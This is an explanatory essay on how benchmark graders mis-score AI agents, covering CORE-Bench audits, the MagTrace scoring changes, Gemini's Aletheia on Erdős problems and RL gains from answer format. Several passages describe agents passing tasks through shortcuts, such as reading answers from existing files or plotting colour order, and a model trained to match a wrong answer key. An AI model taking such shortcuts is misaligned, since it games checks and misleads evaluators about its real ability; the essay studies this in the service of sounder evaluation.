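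False accepts also inflate a strong agent's score less. At these rates, the grader would pass one wrong answer from the strong agent and 16 from the weak one. This makes Opus 4.5's corrected score of 95% more credible than a low score corrected in a similar way. However, the calculation assumes that the grader passes the same share of wrong answers from both agents, and a capable agent may be better at finding shortcuts.

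The designers could have found some of the faults without a capable agent. The formula gives a zero-width interval when answers don't vary, and they knew that most didn't. They could have exposed the problem by giving the grader a correct answer with different rounding, much as Lei and colleagues tested their Spider 2.0 scripts on results that should pass. Kapoor also compares the case to τ-bench's passes for silent agents, but those were false accepts, which nobody would have found by reading failures.

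### Version 1.1

Nadgir and colleagues, who include several of the original developers, examined passes as well as failures for version 1.1. They used language models to search the agents' records for three problems:

- failed runs in which the agent seemed to have solved the task
- passed runs in which the agent hadn't reproduced the paper or had done the final calculation wrongly
- any run in which the agent could get the answer from an existing file with almost no work.

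They then read all the failures themselves, along with the runs the models had flagged. Of the original 45 tasks, 15 contained errors. Seven had grading errors, four were impossible to solve, three had faulty or unclear questions, and one had an answer key that gave the lowest value on an axis when the correct answer was the highest.

A more common problem was that agents could get the right answer without reproducing the result. This was possible in 20 tasks, four of which also contained errors. Agents could guess the label of a blue line from the plotting software's default order of colours, or count the rows marked TRUE in a data file. Because the benchmark tests whether agents can reproduce research, these passes are false accepts even though the answers are correct. Nadgir and colleagues still allowed an agent to pass if it ran only the code needed for the question.

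These shortcuts affected more tasks than the errors did, and a review of failures alone would have missed them, though their existence doesn't show that Opus 4.5 used them in December. Mohl and colleagues independently audited the Easy and Medium levels and also found problems that could raise or lower scores. Agents could often read the answers in plotting code or results files, and exact matching penalised them on questions that didn't explain the required format.

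Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added ten, which left 39. They also changed the grading rules for every agent:

- The interval now has a small margin at each end, about one part in 100,000, so tiny numerical differences no longer matter.
- If the key is a rounded number, the grader also accepts the unrounded result.
- On one task, the grader treats true and false as the same answer whether the agent gives them as text or as logical values.
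- The questions with several valid answers have several accepted answers.

Inspect Evals' *CORE-Bench*, a separate implementation of the benchmark, has had a similar rule since 23 December 2025. The rule rounds the agent's answer to the precision of the key. This works well if the key has enough digits, but with a key of 0.5 it would also accept 0.46.

Human reviewers for version 1.1 still gave failures more attention than passes. They read every failure but only the passes that a language model had flagged, so any false accepts the model missed are still there. The imbalance was greater in the last round of work on CORE-Bench OOD, a companion set of tasks mostly from other fields. After studying the failures in 12 runs, Nadgir and colleagues removed five of the remaining 24 tasks and regraded another. Each removal may be justified, but removing only the flawed tasks that agents fail raises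 the average score.

On version 1.1, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code passed 35 of 39 tasks, or 89.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 76% to 96%. This is lower than the 95.5% from December, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the tasks aren't the same. Newer models did better. Opus 4.6 passed all 39 tasks with CORE-Agent, and several agents based on OpenAI's models passed 38. The December announcement that agents had effectively solved CORE-Bench therefore holds up with the known shortcuts removed, although the exact score of 95% is less certain.

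## An agent for magnetic materials: scoring rules changed after the answers were read

CORE-Bench's developers published scores from before and after their review, but not the effect of each correction. *MagTrace* (Sun and Peng, 2026) describes an agent that searches the scientific literature for a material's magnetic order. After reading answers, Sun and Peng made 49 changes to their scoring rules, and they show how the scores moved as the changes accumulated.

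### One pattern, several descriptions

In a magnetic material, certain atoms behave like tiny magnets, and the pattern of their directions is the material's magnetic order. They all point the same way in a ferromagnet, while in a simple antiferromagnet each one points opposite to its neighbours. A physicist who simulates a material has to start from the right order, and finding it in the literature by hand can take hours or days.

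Physicists describe a crystal by its unit cell, a small box whose copies, placed side by side, fill the whole crystal. The propagation vector describes how the magnetic pattern changes from one box to the next, with one number for each of the three directions. In simple cases, 0 means the magnets in the next box point the same way, and ½ means they point the opposite way. With (0, 0, ½), the pattern repeats every two boxes in the third direction.

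These numbers depend on the choice of box. In La2NiO4, a compound of lanthanum, nickel and oxygen, the nickel atoms lie in flat layers, and within a layer the two opposite directions alternate like the colours of a chessboard. Petsch, Headings and colleagues (2023), in *High-energy spin waves in the spin-1 square-lattice antiferromagnet La2NiO4*, use a box with sides of 3.89 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), although the crystal's actual box at low temperature has sides of about 5.5 ångströms. Both boxes give a correct description:

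| Side of the box | Nickel atoms in each layer of the box | Propagation vector |
|---|---|---|
| 3.89 ångströms | One, so the next box is reversed | (½, ½, 0) |
| 5.5 ångströms | Two, pointing opposite ways, so the next box is the same | (0, 0, 0) |

A grader that compared only the three numbers would treat these as different orders. It couldn't just accept (0, 0, 0) as well, because a ferromagnet has the same vector. *Guidelines for communicating commensurate magnetic structures* (2024), a report from the International Union of Crystallography, notes that scientists have reported thousands of magnetic structures since 1949 without a standard way to describe them. The union approved a standard file format in 2016, but an agent that reads older papers must still handle the older styles.

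### Three conditions and one match rule

MagTrace receives only a material's name. It returns a list of magnetic orders, each with citations and a confidence from 0 to 100. Sun and Peng compared three conditions, all using Claude Sonnet 5:

- **Memory only:** the model answers without looking anything up.
- **Single search:** the model reads the abstracts from one literature search, typically 67 of them, and answers once.
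- **Full agent:** the model searches four databases and reads extracts from papers over as many as 16 rounds.

Each condition produced six answers for each of 18 materials. The answer key, which Sun and Peng compiled from published papers, lists 22 magnetic orders because a few materials have a second phase or an older description that later work revised.

The total score runs from 0 to 1. Correctness makes up 45% of it and the amount of correct detail 25%. The remaining 30% depends equally on whether the citations hold up and whether the model's most confident order is one that scientists still accept. If T is the credit for matched orders, N the number of orders in the key, and c the cost of each unmatched order, then

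recall = T/N

precision = T/(T + Σc)

correctness = 2 · precision · recall/(precision + recall)

The penalty for an order that isn't in the key rises with the model's stated confidence, to 0.6 at a confidence of 80 and 1 at 100. Suppose the key lists one order, and an answer gives that order plus an extra one at a confidence of 80. Precision is then 1/1.6 and correctness is 0.77. Without the penalty, correctness would be 1.

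Under the match rule, two descriptions count as the same order if they have the same type of order and the same propagation vector in the same unit cell. Vectors also match if they differ only in sign or by a shift that leaves the pattern unchanged, or if the crystal's symmetry makes them equivalent. An order that exists only under high pressure, in a magnetic field or in a chemically altered sample counts as a different order. A smaller language model decides conflicts that the code can't resolve, such as whether two boxes describe the same crystal.

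Papers and answers often omit some of this information, so the rule also has to cover blank fields:

| Blank field | How the grader treats it |
|---|---|
| Propagation vector, in the answer only | Matches on the type of order, for half credit |
| Propagation vector, in the key | Matches on the type of order, for full credit |
| Unit cell, in the answer only | Skips the check, but gives three quarters of the credit if both sides state a vector |
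| Transition temperature | Skips the check |
| Magnetic field or pressure | Assumes ordinary conditions |

Leaving out a detail can score better than guessing it. When the model answered from memory, it correctly named the type of order in FePSe3 every time but always added a wrong propagation vector, so each answer failed to match and was penalized. The type alone would have earned half credit. Sun and Peng acknowledge a similar problem with temperature, field and pressure, where a conflict can rule out a match only if the answer states a value. At one stage of development, they required only the full agent to report temperatures, which gave the other two setups an advantage. They now ask all three setups for the same information.

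Rules for scoring blanks affect the three conditions unequally, because the single search left out the propagation vector in 85% of its orders, the full agent in 50%, and memory in 32%.

### How 49 changes moved the scores

In the table below, each row includes the changes in the rows above it. The first number is the total score, and the number in brackets is correctness.

| Change | Full agent | Single search | Memory only |
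|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.712 (0.695) | 0.567 (0.519) | 0.529 (0.560) |
| Pair answers with the key so that the most orders match | 0.721 (0.708) | 0.567 (0.519) | 0.528 (0.568) |
| Treat a ferromagnet's blank vector as (0, 0, 0) | 0.748 (0.739) | 0.606 (0.569) | 0.528 (0.568) |
| 4 corrections of misread answers | 0.780 (0.767) | 0.609 (0.574) | 0.528 (0.568) |
| Charge nothing for restated orders, or for supported orders under other conditions | 0.783 (0.774) | 0.625 (0.610) | 0.536 (0.585) |
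| 23 corrections | 0.802 (0.789) | 0.624 (0.587) | 0.533 (0.541) |
| Name the material for the citation judge | 0.800 (0.829) | 0.652 (0.698) | 0.543 (0.541) |
| 5 corrections | 0.812 (0.839) | 0.652 (0.698) | 0.536 (0.531) |
| Compare unit cells only if both sides state a vector | 0.825 (0.851) | 0.663 (0.723) | 0.543 (0.531) |
| 7 corrections | 0.825 (0.851) | 0.659 (0.716) | 0.546 (0.531) |
| 5 changes made after reading the full agent's final answers | 0.839 (0.874) | 0.676 (0.743) | 0.548 (0.536) |

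Adding up the steps by type gives a clearer picture of the total scores:

| Type of change | Full agent | Single search | Memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 corrections of misread answers | +0.063 | −0.002 | −0.007 |
| 4 decisions about what deserves credit | +0.052 | +0.066 | +0.014 |
| Citation judge | −0.002 | +0.028 | +0.010 |
| Last 5 changes | +0.014 | +0.017 | +0.002 |
| All 49 | +0.127 | +0.109 | +0.019 |

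These sums are approximate, since the effect of a change can depend on which others came before it.

The corrections fixed the scorer's misreadings of some notations for vectors, symmetry labels and unit cells, and one case where it took "no long-range order" to mean that the material was ordered. Such fixes do not necessarily make a grader more lenient. The group of 23 lowered memory's correctness from 0.585 to 0.541.

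Only the full agent gained overall from the corrections. It reads extracts from the full text of freely available papers, so it may reproduce more of their varied notation. But Sun and Peng found the scoring errors by reading answers, and if they studied the full agent's answers most closely, they would have found more of the errors that hurt it. They read every answer that a change affected, which guards against bad corrections but not against having searched some answers more closely than others.

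The decisions about credit are more open to argument. Reading a ferromagnet's blank vector as (0, 0, 0) is the easiest to defend, because the value follows from the definition of a ferromagnet. It also raised the single search's score by 0.039, more than any other single decision or correction did. Comparing unit cells only when both sides state a vector is reasonable too, since the cell is there to define what the vector means. Choosing the pairing with the most matches slightly favours the agent, much like using the best matching of groups when scoring a clustering.

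The rule about other conditions involves the most judgment. The key usually lists one order per material, but a literature search also finds orders published for materials under pressure or in single atomic layers. Of the single search's 255 unmatched orders, 192 described something other than the ordinary bulk crystal. Penalizing a true statement because the key omits it seems unfair, so such an order is no longer penalized if the abstract of a cited paper supports it.

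A language model, the citation judge, decides whether the abstract supports the claim. It found support for 244 of the 255 unmatched orders from the single search, but for only 12 of the 95 from memory. The same rule applies to every model, but it mainly helps one with access to abstracts. Users may want that from a literature tool, but it also makes correctness now depend partly on citations, which already count separately toward the total score.

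Because of this dependence, a later change to the judge had a surprisingly large effect. At first, the judge wasn't told which material a claim was about, and it sometimes rejected claims because the abstract also discussed another material. Naming the material changed many verdicts to "supported". The single search's correctness rose from 0.587 to 0.698, the largest change in the table, while memory's stayed the same. Sun and Peng labelled 31 hard cases by hand to check that the new judge was better and not just more lenient. The old version was wrong on 19 and the new one on 8. In most of the remaining errors, the judge was too generous, usually accepting a specific magnetic pattern when the abstract gave only a general one.

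### Which conclusions depend on the changes

The three total scores stay in the same order in every row, with the full agent first and memory last. The gaps change considerably:

| Difference | Original rules | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Total: full agent minus memory | 0.183 | 0.291 |
| Total: full agent minus single search | 0.145 | 0.163 |
| Total: single search minus memory | 0.038 | 0.128 |
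| Correctness: single search minus memory | −0.041 | 0.207 |

The full agent scores well above both alternatives under either set of rules, but the advantage of a single search over memory depends on the rules. Sun and Peng treat differences below about 0.05 as noise, so these two conditions are practically tied under the original rules. On correctness alone, memory scores higher under the original rules, the two are level once a ferromagnet's blank vector counts as (0, 0, 0), and the single search scores much higher under the final rules. Sun and Peng describe the total score as rising in two steps of similar size, 0.128 from memory to a single search and 0.163 from there to the full agent, but this is true only under the final rules.

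An unchanged order among three conditions isn't strong evidence that the changes were harmless, because only three pairs could have reversed. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, re-graded saved runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, after its maintainers corrected the grader for its banking tasks. In those runs, the correction turned no pass into a failure, but it still reversed 4 of the 136 pairs among 17 submissions and moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

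### How far the safeguards go

Reading answers before settling the scoring rules is often necessary. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the researchers read responses beside their scores and discovered that a parsing bug had created a false gap of 48 percentage points in a test of factual recall. But reading answers can also change what people are willing to accept. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of nine developers, calls this "criteria drift". Two of the developers began by failing any output that listed items other than proper nouns. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks how much of this drift is real refinement and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs people happened to see.

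As precautions, Sun and Peng re-scored saved answers instead of collecting new ones and applied every change to all three conditions. CORE-Bench's reviewers, by contrast, had re-read one agent's failures. Sun and Peng also left some unfavourable results unchanged. For example, on Ba2YReO6, the full agent usually loses credit for following a 2025 study that disagrees with the older paper on which the answer key is based.

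They committed the rule about restated orders and other conditions to their code repository before computing its effect, so they couldn't have chosen it because it raised a particular score. Its immediate effect on correctness was small, at most 0.036. Most of its eventual benefit to the single search came with the later change to the citation judge, which the commitment didn't cover.

Their pre-registration, a plan written before most of the experiment, also covered only part of the scoring. After running three materials in an early version, they fixed the weights of the score's four parts and three rules for reporting it, but not how to match magnetic orders or what to penalize. The full agent ranks first under all 1,771 combinations of weights they tried.

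Sun and Peng also checked the match rule. They switched off each test that can reject a match outright, one at a time, and re-scored all 975 comparisons between a reported order and an order in the key. For this check they also switched off the language models that settle disputes about cells and temperatures. The table shows how the total scores changed.

| Test switched off | Pairs it had rejected first | Full agent | Single search | Memory only |
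|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of order | 255 | +0.005 | +0.023 | +0.002 |
| Magnetic field or pressure | 93 | +0.002 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| Temperature | 40 | +0.012 | 0.000 | +0.002 |
| Direction of the magnets | 24 | −0.008 | −0.001 | +0.017 |
| Unit cell | 9 | +0.001 | 0.000 | +0.005 |

Three other tests made no difference. Removing the test for the direction of the magnets changes the full agent's lead over memory the most, but the lead would still be 0.265, so no single test in the match rule is responsible for the result. The audit doesn't cover combinations of tests, or the decisions about partial credit and costs that changed the scores most.

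The full agent's final run came after 44 of the 49 changes. Under the rules then in force, it scored 0.825 and memory scored 0.546, a lead of 0.279. Fitting the rules to the full agent's final answers can therefore explain very little of the reported lead of 0.291. However, earlier versions of the agent had already answered questions about some of the same materials, so the rules may still suit these materials better than others. The final agent could also call the match rule then in force as a tool while it worked. It might have written different answers with the original rule, so its starting score of 0.712 is hypothetical.

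The published uncertainty ranges don't account for the changes to the scoring rules. Sun and Peng give the single search's lead over memory on correctness as 0.207, with a 95% interval from 0.082 to 0.362. They calculated the interval by drawing new sets of 18 materials from the existing ones and scoring each set under the final rules. Under the original rules, the same difference was −0.041, well outside the interval. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes the "garden of forking paths" argument that choices made after seeing the data can invalidate a statistical result even if the researchers run only one test. Scoring new materials under the final rules, without further changes, would show how much of the difference remains.

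The scoring rules matter more when the conditions' scores are closer together. With Claude Opus 5.5 in place of Sonnet 5, memory alone scores 0.805 and the full agent scores 0.831. That lead of 0.026 is within the uncertainty Sun and Peng report, and is about a quarter of the 0.108 that the scoring changes added to the full agent's lead with Sonnet 5.

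## Erdős problems: solutions that are correct only under an unintended reading

Open problems in mathematics have no answer key like the one Sun and Peng could compile from published papers, so experts have to read each proposed solution and judge whether the argument is valid and whether it answers the intended question. When Google DeepMind tested an agent on 700 open problems in December 2025, most of the agent's valid solutions answered a question other than the intended one.

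The problems come from Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century Hungarian mathematician. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, which in early 2026 listed 1,179 problems and marked 41% of them as solved. "Open" on the site means roughly that at least one mathematician searched online for a published solution and didn't find one.

### From 700 problems to 13 solutions

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains the three parts of the agent, Aletheia. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for mistakes, and a reviser corrects them. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the agent reaches its limit. All three parts run on Google's Gemini models and work in ordinary mathematical prose.

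| Stage | Solutions left |
|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 |
| Aletheia's verifier approved a solution | 212 |
| Mathematicians kept it after a quick check | 27 |
| Domain experts found that it answered the intended problem | 13 |

Most of the mathematicians who did the quick check weren't experts in the relevant field. Feng and colleagues accepted some noise at this stage so that their few experts had less to read. Twelve of the 212 solutions received no clear verdict, for example because the question was too open-ended. The other 200 divide as follows:

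| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but only under an unintended reading | 50 | 25.0% |
| Valid and answers the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

A grader that accepted any valid reading of a problem would count 63 successes, or 31.5%, nearly five times the 6.5% under the intended reading. As shares of all 700 problems, the two scores are 9.0% and 1.9%.

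The count of 63 is less certain than the count of 13. Only 27 solutions reached the domain experts, so at least 36 of the 63 must have been eliminated at the quick check, presumably because they answered the wrong question. Experts can also disagree. Four of five mathematicians accepted Aletheia's original solution to problem 1051, but the fifth rejected it because it called an important step "standard" without proving it. They never reached agreement, and the published solution comes from another run.

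Of the 13 solutions that answered the intended problem, nine were already in the literature, and none of the other four would merit a research paper by itself. Checking the literature and the intended meaning took longer than any other step, so a grader that accepted any valid reading would also skip some of the hardest work.

### Why misreadings are common among the successes

The 50 unintended solutions probably arose because misreadings often make a problem easier, and the test keeps only the problems for which the agent found a solution. Luck doesn't explain them, because a flawed proof of one statement will almost never be a valid proof of another, although a wrong number can easily match an answer key by accident.

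Suppose an agent misreads 70 of 700 problems and solves 50 of those because the misreading made them easy. It reads the other 630 correctly and solves 2% of them, about 13. Although the agent misread only a tenth of the problems, about four fifths of its valid solutions answer the wrong question. Aletheia's rate of misreading is unknown because nobody graded the problems for which it returned nothing.

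The verifier offered little protection against misreadings because it had no more information about the intended meaning than the generator did. It could approve a sound proof of the wrong statement.

### The conventions that Aletheia didn't have

Some of the 50 problems had errors or omissions on the website or in Erdős's own papers. Most of the time, though, Feng and colleagues trace the misreading to conventions. Bloom's site explains how it uses certain terms and symbols, and nobody had given Aletheia these explanations. One of their examples is the symbol ∗ for convolution, an operation that combines two functions f and g. It has two standard meanings:

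- additive convolution: (f ∗ g)(n) = Σ f(a)g(b), summed over all pairs with a + b = n
- Dirichlet convolution: (f ∗ g)(n) = Σ f(a)g(b), summed over all pairs with a × b = n

Problem 66 shows how much this can matter, though Aletheia didn't necessarily misread it. It asks whether there is a set A of whole numbers for which (1_A ∗ 1_A)(n)/log n approaches a nonzero limit as n grows. The function 1_A equals 1 for numbers in A and 0 otherwise, so the convolution counts ordered pairs of numbers from A whose sum, or product, is n, depending on the reading. If A contains every positive whole number, the count for n = 7 is six with addition (1 + 6, 2 + 5 and so on) and two with multiplication (1 × 7 and 7 × 1).

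The intended meaning is additive, and the problem was still open when Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose it for *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of especially hard problems. Under the Dirichlet reading, it takes three steps:

1. If n is prime, the only ways to write it as a product are 1 × n and n × 1, so the count is at most 2.
2. There are infinitely many primes, and 2/log n approaches zero as they grow.
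3. The ratio therefore can't approach any limit other than zero, and the answer is no.

This proof is correct but doesn't address the open problem. Erdős expected the answer to the additive question to be no as well. If he was right, a grader that checked only the final yes or no would pass the three-step proof.

### Erdős-75, where the published problem was wrong

Erdős-75 is about graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed so that no two linked points share a colour. The problem is to find a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest infinity larger than that of the whole numbers. The graph must also meet a second condition. For any ε > 0, once n is large enough, every piece of the graph with n points must contain more than n^(1 − ε) points with no links between them.

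Aletheia found a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson had published in 2020. The theorem gives a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any piece with n points needs at most log₂(log₂ n) + 3 colours. A piece with 65,536 points therefore needs at most seven colours, so at least 9,363 of its points must share a colour. Points of the same colour have no links between them. The share of points in this unlinked set can shrink as n grows, but so slowly that the set always exceeds the required size once n is large enough.

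The solution is valid, and the problem it solves isn't trivial. However, outside experts told Feng and colleagues that Erdős had also meant the graph to have only ℵ₁ points, and the theorem as Aletheia used it sets no such limit. Erdős included this condition in a 1982 paper with two colleagues but left it out of a 1995 paper, and Bloom's site accurately copied the 1995 version. Knowing the site's conventions wouldn't have helped, because Aletheia solved the problem exactly as published, but the solution still isn't among the 13.

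### Who is at fault, and what the 50 solutions show

If a symbol has two standard meanings and the task doesn't specify one, the evaluator is mainly at fault. The agent is also partly to blame if its reading makes the problem suspiciously easy. A mathematician who solved a famous open problem in three lines would probably check the definitions, and Aletheia could do the same because it can search the web. For Erdős-75, the fault lies with the published statement.

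But an agent can be blameless for choosing an unintended reading and still not have shown the ability the test is meant to measure. In the grid example at the start, agents find the same square whether they write the row or the column first, whereas an agent that reads ∗ as Dirichlet convolution solves a different and much easier problem. Crediting that solution is reasonable if the test measures whether agents can prove a statement as written, but not if it measures whether they can solve open problems.

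A fairer approach is to treat the 50 misread problems as untested. The agent then scores 13 out of 150, or 8.7%, without gaining credit for the easier problems or losing credit because of the missing conventions.

The 50 solutions show that Aletheia can write valid proofs, some of them on nontrivial questions, but not whether it could have solved the intended versions. It solved 13 of the other 650 problems, or 2%, so if the 50 were about equally hard, it would have solved about one of them. Rerunning the 50 with the conventions stated would give a better estimate. Doing so from the start would probably have prevented many misleading successes and added few real ones.

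### Why formal proof checking doesn't settle the matter

A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. This would have exposed the 137 flawed solutions, but not necessarily the 50 misreadings, because Lean checks only that a proof is valid for a particular formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement means what the problem's author intended.

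Problem 728, for example, is about how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where ! means factorial, as in 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, has an old and a corrected version of the problem. In the old version, a and b only had to be larger than εn and the gap larger than C log n, for any positive ε and C.

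If ε is less than 1, setting a = b = n satisfies this. Both products are then n! × n!, so one divides the other. The gap is n, which is larger than C log n once n is large enough. Lean would accept this proof, although we learn nothing from it about the question Erdős had in mind.

The corrected version considers only small ε and adds an upper limit, requiring the gap to lie between C log n and C′ log n for any C′ larger than C. With C = 1 and C′ = 2, setting a = b = n would require n to be less than 2 log n, which is never true. The informal statement also lacked the upper limit, so the translation into Lean hadn't caused the problem.

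Sothanaphan (2026) recounts the solution in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof from Harmonic's AI system Aristotle, based on an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem statement on Bloom's site was vague at the time, and the proof settled one version of it. Participants in the site's forum worked out which version Erdős had probably meant and called the proof a partial result. Barreto went back to the two systems, which produced a Lean proof of the agreed version on 6 January. Both proofs were formal, but people had to decide which one solved the problem. They decided after seeing the first proof, but they made the requirement stricter, so the change didn't favour the AI.

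Sometimes the readings have different answers. Problem 741 involves the density of a set, roughly the share of whole numbers it contains, which mathematicians define in several ways. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, an AI agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the lower-density version remains open. As with the ambiguous database questions, a grader that accepts any reading could pass both a "yes" and a "no".

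*Formal Conjectures* has corrected 291 statements that didn't match the intended problem, including 23 where the source had left a convention unstated. In problem 128, for example, every "subgraph" with at least half the points must have more than a certain number of links. The original 1993 paper says "induced subgraph", which keeps all the links between the chosen points. Without "induced", a subgraph can leave out every link, so no graph meets the condition and the claim is vacuously true.

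Such errors don't always make a problem easier. In an audit of 100 statements from the collection, 14 didn't match their sources. Four of these were impossible to prove, seven were at least as hard as the originals, and only three were weaker. The maintainers still inspect every solution to an open problem by hand, in case it relies on an error in the statement.

### Progress since the Aletheia test

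The 6.5% comes from a system built on a November 2025 model, and Feng and colleagues found the January 2026 model substantially stronger. In February 2026, they ran Aletheia twice, with newer models, on FirstProof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions weren't yet public. Most of the experts consulted accepted four solutions from one run and five from the other, covering six different problems. For one of those six, Aletheia produced an accepted solution in one run but misinterpreted the question in the other.

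AI has since solved much more important problems. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found using Claude Fable 5. OpenAI proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. *Formal Conjectures* already contained formal statements of both problems, so nobody could choose a convenient reading after seeing the proofs.

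Adamczewski and Bloom also fixed the reading in advance for the 68 conjectures in their benchmark. If a problem had several possible meanings, Bloom chose the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 on a budget of $300 each. Across all attempts, including some with larger budgets, it resolved five. One of the five was a question Erdős first asked in 1931.

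## Training and harness gains: skill or format?

Developers often retrain a model or rewrite its harness and then report a higher score. The system may be solving more tasks, or only writing its answers the way the grader expects. The agent in the earlier example solved 40 of 100 tasks but wrote only 28 of those answers in the stated convention. If training taught it only the convention, its stated-convention score would rise from about 32% to 43%, while its favourable-reading score would stay at about 60%.

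The problem is especially common in reinforcement learning. A model attempts tasks, a program grades the answers, and training makes the behaviour that earned high grades more likely. If the program rejects correct answers in the wrong format, the model can earn higher grades by fixing its format, even if it gets no better at the tasks.

### Untrained models that scored too low

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Most measured their gains from a starting score well below what others had reported for the same untrained model. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did in other evaluations. Chandak and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes: answer formats, parsing, the randomness setting used to generate text, limits on output length, and prompts without solved examples.

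Two of the papers tested small Qwen models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The higher scores in the table come from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which tested many models with the same software and averaged three runs on MATH500.

| Untrained model | Score in the criticised paper | Score in the standardised evaluation |
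|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0% | 51.7% |

The larger model's lower score comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, 2025), which reported that training helped even when the rewards were unrelated to the right answer. The next table compares the gains first reported there, as Chandak and colleagues quote them, with both starting scores.

| What training rewarded | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
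|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 points | 13.9 points |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 26.5 | 11.6 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 9.7 |
| Correct answers to a single problem | 24.4 | 9.5 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| The right format | 16.4 | 1.5 |

Measured against the higher starting score, rewarding format produces almost no gain, and random rewards help much less than they seemed to. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper of the same name, notes that some of the gain remains after the correction.

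However, the last column mixes scores from two evaluations, which assumes that the trained models would score the same under the standardised evaluation as they did in the original paper. If the standardised evaluation added 15 points to every model's score, the original gains would be unchanged. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and couldn't run the trained models, which hadn't been released. In an online discussion of their findings, they accepted the milder conclusion that the papers gave too little evidence for confidence in their claims.

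Hochlehnert and colleagues tested some trained and untrained models in the same way, though the training methods were different. Three trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, against 64.3% untrained, and a trained version of the smaller model scored 73.5%, against 51.7%. So reinforcement learning can raise scores a good deal even when the untrained model is tested fairly. Some of the gain could still come from format, since a more tolerant grader doesn't help a model that never commits to an answer.

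The Spurious Rewards team responded to the differing baselines with more experiments in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, which reports that their results hold across several prompts. It also reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text improved the untrained 7B model's MATH500 score by 19.4% compared with Qwen's default prompt, and beat the prompt that Hochlehnert and colleagues used. If that figure is in percentage points, like the gains in the table, a nonsense prompt helps almost as much as training with random rewards. These results support the original measurements, but they also support the critics' main point that much of the improvement was available without any training.

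Shao has since revised the paper's abstract, which now says the gains from random rewards don't reflect genuine improvements in capability. The 2026 ICML version, also called *Spurious Rewards*, attributes them to a bias in the training algorithm, GRPO, that can amplify the model's existing tendencies. Qwen's math models, for instance, often write solutions in the style of Python code without running it. Llama and OLMo models didn't show the same gains. Amplifying a tendency makes the model use an existing method more often, which is neither a new skill nor just a change in format.

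### One solved problem

The 36.0% for the smaller model comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), another of the criticised papers. Its main result is that training on a single problem raised the score to 73.6%. Experiments in an appendix test whether the training only corrected the format. The grader expects the final answer in a box, a standard piece of mathematical typesetting. All the results below are for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500, and the last three use the same solved problem.

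| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained, normal grader | 36.0% |
| Untrained, language-model judge that ignores the box | 35.8% |
| Untrained, with the solved problem in the prompt | 59.0% |
| Trained on the problem, with a reward for any answer the grader could read | 65.4% |
| Trained on the problem, with a reward for the correct answer | 72.8% |

Training on this problem gained 37 points. Rewarding answers for being readable, whether or not they were right, achieved about 29 of them, so a large share of the improvement didn't depend on feedback about correctness. The remaining 7 points did, and they are the experiment's best evidence for better reasoning.

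Yet the grader hadn't been missing many correct answers. Only about 60% of the untrained model's responses contained a box, but a judge that looked for the right answer anywhere in the response gave almost the same score as the grader. The unboxed responses mostly didn't contain the right answer. Perhaps the model drifted off topic or stopped before finishing, and the format reward taught it to reach a conclusion. Re-scoring saved outputs with a better extraction rule, as in the earlier experiments, can't recover an answer that the model never wrote.

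If the judge is right, parsing explains almost none of the 16-point gap between the disputed baselines of 36.0% and 51.7%. In that case, the prompt or the generation settings must have changed what the model wrote.

Putting the solved problem in the prompt is a useful comparison because it requires no training. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 51.0% to 75.4%, while training on the problem raised it to 79.2%. Chandak and colleagues argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat such a prompt. Training on the problem beat it by about 4 points, compared with a 28-point gain over the model's original score.

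The training problem also had an imprecise answer key. The correct wind speed is about 12.699, but the key has 12.8. In 128 attempts, the untrained 1.5B model answered 12.7 in 58% of cases and 12.8 in 6%. Within 100 steps of training, its accuracy on the problem approached 100%, so it had learned to give the key's 12.8 instead of the more accurate 12.7. This evidently did little harm, since the scores on other problems kept rising.

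### Rewarding format alone

If training on format alone raises a score, researchers can use it as a control and credit their method only with any further gain. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* to test RENT, which rewards a model for being confident in what it writes, without checking the answer. They report that Qwen2.5-Math models often scored zero or nearly zero before RENT training because they didn't follow the instructions, so the gains over those scores look enormous.

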